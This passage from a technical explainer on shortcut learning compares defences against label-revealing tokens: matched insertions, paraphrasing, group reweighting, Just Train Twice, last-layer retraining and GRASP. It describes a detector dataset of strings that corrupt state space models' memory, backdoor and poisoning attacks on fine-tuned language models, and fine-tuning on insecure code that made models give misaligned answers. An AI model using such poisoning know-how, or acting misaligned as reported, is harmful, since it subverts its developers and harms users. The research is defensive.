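| 100 | 66.7% | 42.9% | 0.035 bits |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Making only half of the matching insertions removes about 85% of the information the token carries about the label. If one label has more examples than the other, the developer has to insert the token into the same share of each label's examples, rather than the same number. In a set of 900 harmless comments and 100 toxic ones, a token in 50 of each would still be a strong sign of toxicity, because half of the comments with the token would be toxic, compared with a tenth of all comments.

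Matching single words across labels isn't always enough. In the ordered-pair design, #0 and #1 each have zero mutual information with the label, but networks still learned the shortcut. The insertions also have to match in order, position and formatting.

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) built a dataset this way to train a detector of malicious text. The malicious text consists of short strings that corrupt the memory of state space models, which are language models that read a text in sequence and keep a running summary of it. The dataset contains two copies of each of 2,483 résumés, one with up to two harmful strings inserted at random places and the other with harmless strings at the same places. The 15 harmful and 15 harmless strings have similar structures. For example, "System: Windows 10" is a harmless counterpart to "System: !!! SPAM DETECTED !!!".

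Without the harmless copies, any inserted string would mean that a résumé was malicious, so its presence would carry 1 bit of information about the label. With them, it still carries about 0.25 bits, because the unmodified résumés are all harmless. Half of the résumés with insertions are malicious, and the string's position doesn't indicate which. The résumé's own content doesn't either, because every résumé appears in all three versions.

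The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.3% for whole documents and averaged 91.6% on attack strings that differed in structure from those in training. These scores don't measure how much the harmless copies helped. That would require comparing the detector with one trained without them. More direct evidence comes from the internal signals that the detector reads, which are not just a reaction to inserted text. In a separate set of research abstracts with the same kinds of insertions, harmful strings triggered the most distinctive of these signals more often than ordinary text did, while harmless strings triggered them less often in nearly every layer.

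A developer can build matched insertions only for cues that someone has thought of. When Wang and colleagues added swapped examples to stop a model from recognising instructions by their type, they found that the model also relied on position.

### Rewriting the text

A developer can paraphrase the training data without knowing which token was inserted. A language model rewrites every text, and the developer hopes that this removes stray words. Mateos Salles and colleagues tested this on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They put a label-revealing token into every training review, had a language model paraphrase the result, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then inserted tokens into clean test reviews and measured how often the prediction moved away from the true label. This rate, called the manipulation success rate, was 50.1% without paraphrasing and 18.8%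 with it.

The improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest. If a model always follows the token and the researchers insert the same label's token into a balanced test set, the model is wrong on half of the reviews, so 50% would mean complete control. At the other end, DistilBERT misclassifies about 20% of these reviews even after ordinary training. The rate also hardly depended on how many tokens survived the paraphrasing:

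| Inserted token | Survived, Llama 3 8B | Manipulation success | Survived, Qwen2 7B | Manipulation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | 18.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Colour | 15.9% | 21.1% | 5.7% | 17.9% |
| Date | 12.0% | 20.4% | 11.0% | 18.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 9.9% | 19.4% | 4.9% | 18.8% |
| HTML tag | 6.7% | 21.5% | 3.1% | 18.9% |

Most of the remaining 18.8% is therefore probably ordinary error. Mateos Salles and colleagues write that paraphrasing models kept dates and country names, but in this experiment paraphrasing preserved only about a tenth of the dates and a fifth of the country names.

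Names of people, places and companies survived paraphrasing much more often. Most models kept inserted names such as "Einstein", "Tokyo" and "Harvard" in 40% to 80% of reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters kept nearly as many as one with 8 billion. A paraphrasing model can easily treat a name as part of the review's meaning. For example, one model turned a stray "Argentina" after the word "biopic" into the subject of the film. Gemma 7B removed most names, but often because it produced fragments and instructions instead of a paraphrase.

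The researchers then picked eight combinations of model, dataset and word pair in which more than 75% of the insertions had survived. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the paraphrased data and inserted the word for the opposite label into clean test reviews. Between 62.4% and 85.2% of predictions changed. This share can't exceed the model's clean accuracy, because wrong predictions already matched the inserted word's label. In most cases accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, so the models almost always predicted the label associated with the inserted word. Since the researchers selected these combinations for high survival, the result shows the word's effect when paraphrasing fails to remove it but doesn't measure how often that happens.

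The three grammar checkers that the researchers tested did worse, leaving about 70% to 95% of the inserted words in place. This is unsurprising, since such tools are designed to correct errors while keeping the author's vocabulary.

Paraphrasing mostly removed inserted punctuation and HTML tags, so Mateos Salles and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no existing checker or preprocessor can sanitise a dataset. Their conclusion is reasonable for grammar checkers and for names that fit into a sentence. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, which covers the same model families and datasets, makes the more moderate claim that paraphrasing is a partial defence against easy insertions.

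Low survival doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the token either. In the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, an actor's name in about 25 reviews was enough to affect GPT-2. Paraphrasing can also reduce accuracy on the original wording. Training on paraphrases of clean reviews lowered it by 3.7 points for DistilBERT and by 19.3 points for DialoGPT, a model built for conversation, but didn't lower it for a larger Snowflake model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports similar results for backdoors in models fine-tuned with LoRA, where defences such as translating a text into another language and back only sometimes made attacks less successful and often reduced clean accuracy.

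### Reweighting groups

Training can also give more weight to examples where the token points to the wrong label. Researchers usually divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. They judge a network by its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy.

Take 10,000 invented reviews in which #1 is a good but imperfect sign of praise:

| Group | Reviews | Weight per review | Total weight |
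|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with #1 | 4,750 | 1 | 4,750 |
| Positive, without #1 | 250 | 19 | 4,750 |
| Negative, with #1 | 250 | 19 | 4,750 |
| Negative, without #1 | 4,750 | 1 | 4,750 |

After reweighting, the token has zero mutual information with the label, as it does after matched insertions. A developer can get the same balance by sampling the small groups more often, or by discarding reviews until every group has 250. Discarding is simple but leaves only 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews.

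Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i,$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, points out two drawbacks. It requires a group label for every training example, and it can overfit the small groups, so it needs strong regularisation. A large network can memorise 500 exceptions, after which their loss is close to zero and a weight of 19 makes little difference.

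Reweighting requires some exceptions to the shortcut. If every positive review contains #1 and no negative one does, two of the four groups are empty, and no weight can help. When some exceptions exist, the analysis in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* supports balancing the groups. It implies that a network learns the shortcut more slowly when exceptions are more common, and balancing has the same effect as adding exceptions.

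### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, and impossible if nobody has identified the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's own mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a first network in the usual way, but only for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Repeat each of these examples several times in the training set, and keep one copy of every other example.
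4. Train a second network on the new set.

In the invented dataset, a first network that classifies by #1 alone would misclassify only the 500 exceptions. Repeating each of them 19 times would balance the groups without group labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The method still needs a small validation set with group labels, so someone has to know what the shortcut is. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on this set to choose the length of the first stage and the number of repetitions, and found the labels essential.

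The method assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions. If training stops too early, the network's mistakes are close to random. If training continues too long, the network memorises the exceptions, leaving no mistakes to collect. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the first stage must last at least until the shortcut dominates the network's predictions. The extremely rare exceptions in their theorem are ideal for the method, because the network misclassifies nearly all of them and few other examples. When exceptions are more common, the first stage has to end before the network learns the content.

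If every training review contains a redundant token, the first network makes no mistakes once it has learned the token, so the second stage repeats ordinary training.

Repeating a first network's mistakes when training a second could even increase reliance on the token if the token overrides the content in setting the label. In the data of Bastings and colleagues, five sixths of the reviews have no complete shortcut, and a pretrained network might learn to classify those first. Its mistakes would then be mostly the reviews whose inserted token contradicts the content, and repeating them would teach the second network to follow the token more closely. The same could happen with a backdoor, where the attacker's relabelled examples look like exceptions to the real task.

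### Retraining the last layer

Some remedies repair a finished network, as Eshuijs and colleagues did when they disabled the attention heads that respond to actors' names. Last-layer retraining is the most common of these:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Freeze everything except the final layer, so that the network turns each text into a fixed list of features.
3. Replace the final layer with a new one and train it on held-out examples.

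The third step is ordinary logistic regression, so it takes very little compute. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out set contains equal numbers of examples from every group.

Retraining only the final layer assumes that the network has learned features for both the token and the content, and that only the final layer weights them wrongly. Suppose the final layer computes $5t + 0.5c$, where $t$ is a token feature and $c$ a content feature. On balanced data, a new final layer can learn to ignore $t$ and rely on $c$. But if no combination of the frozen features distinguishes praise from criticism, a new final layer can't do so either, and the developer has to retrain earlier layers on data from which they can learn the content.

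Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that the assumption often holds approximately for images, since most of the damage in their small vision transformer was in its final layer. It is also plausible for a pretrained language model, which already represents sentiment before fine-tuning. In the XOR analysis, when exceptions are extremely rare, the network hardly learns the XOR during the period that the theorem covers, so last-layer retraining would fail in the same case that suits Just Train Twice. When exceptions were more common in the simulations, some hidden units did learn the XOR, and a new final layer could give those units more weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that deep feature reweighting works this way. Their simulated networks had only ten hidden units in these runs, so this mechanism is possible but not yet established for large models.

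Earlier work found that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out set is a random part of the imbalanced training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training examples of a class converge on a single point, but the networks did not collapse within the usual length of training. If they had, the held-out examples might have given the new layer better information, because their features would not have collapsed.

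The benefit of last-layer retraining seems to come from group balance in the held-out data. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but a large improvement when the held-out set was better balanced. Two variants that seemed to work without group labels in fact balanced the groups indirectly, one by equalising the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Last-layer retraining can therefore make use of balanced data with little compute, but it still needs that data.

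### Removing a direction from the gradients

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes a method, GRASP, that needs neither exceptions nor labels for the shortcut. It assumes that an unwanted pattern shared by all the training data pushes the weights in one consistent direction, while a complex task pushes them in many. The method has three stages:

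1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual.
2. In each weight matrix that changed, find the single strongest direction of change, given by the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the update.
3. Discard the result and fine-tune again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top.$$

The model keeps what it has already learned along this direction but stops learning more. GRASP was tested on fine-tuning data with unwanted side effects. In one case, training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

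| Fine-tuning data | Side effect, ordinary | Side effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, all answers | 59.1% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Insecure code, coherent answers only | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | same | same |
| Bad medical advice, coherent answers only | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | 13.7-point shift to the right | 6.1-point shift | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

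Excluding incoherent answers lowers the 59.1% to 4.0%, so the fall to zero is smaller than it looks. On financial advice, the model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP reduced the harm that fine-tuning did but did not improve on the original model.

None of these tests used an inserted token, and a two-label task may suit the method badly. The researchers prove that the direction they find matches the true spurious direction with a similarity of at least about

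$$1 - \frac{2m}{s\sqrt{r}},$$

leaving out a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $s$ is the strength of the spurious push, $m$ the strength of the task's push, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the spurious push is five times as strong and the task spreads over 16 directions, the similarity is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task has one direction, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. Sentiment classification has a single contrast, positive against negative, that both the token and the content push on. The strongest direction might therefore be sentiment itself, and removing it would damage the task.

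### Training on a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, change which training examples are selected and leave the final training run unchanged. They first train a network to learn mainly the shortcut by giving more weight, after each pass, to the examples it already fits well. They then freeze it and train a second network whose outputs are added to the first one's log-probabilities. Since the first network already accounts for the shortcut, the second has to learn what is missing, mostly the content.

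The method scores each example by its average loss during training under each of the two networks. Average loss takes little compute and estimates how much a network has to memorise an example. The method first keeps examples with a high loss under the biased network, because the shortcut doesn't fit them. It then fills the remaining places with other examples, chosen to range from easy to difficult content when the selection is small.

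The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. The last three columns use 10% of the training data.

| Dataset | All data | Selected by the two scores | Selected at random | Random, balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 92.7% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 1.8% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 51.1% | 84.0% |

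On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, random selection with known groups did about as well, so the benefit there probably comes from finding the exceptions and balancing the data. The content score may also help on the other two datasets, although the balanced selection of coloured digits varied widely between runs. The smaller dataset lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Fazla and Hashemi tested only images. On reviews with overriding tokens, their method could go wrong in the same way as Just Train Twice. If the biased network learned sentiment before the token, the relabelled reviews would have the highest loss, and the method would keep them first.
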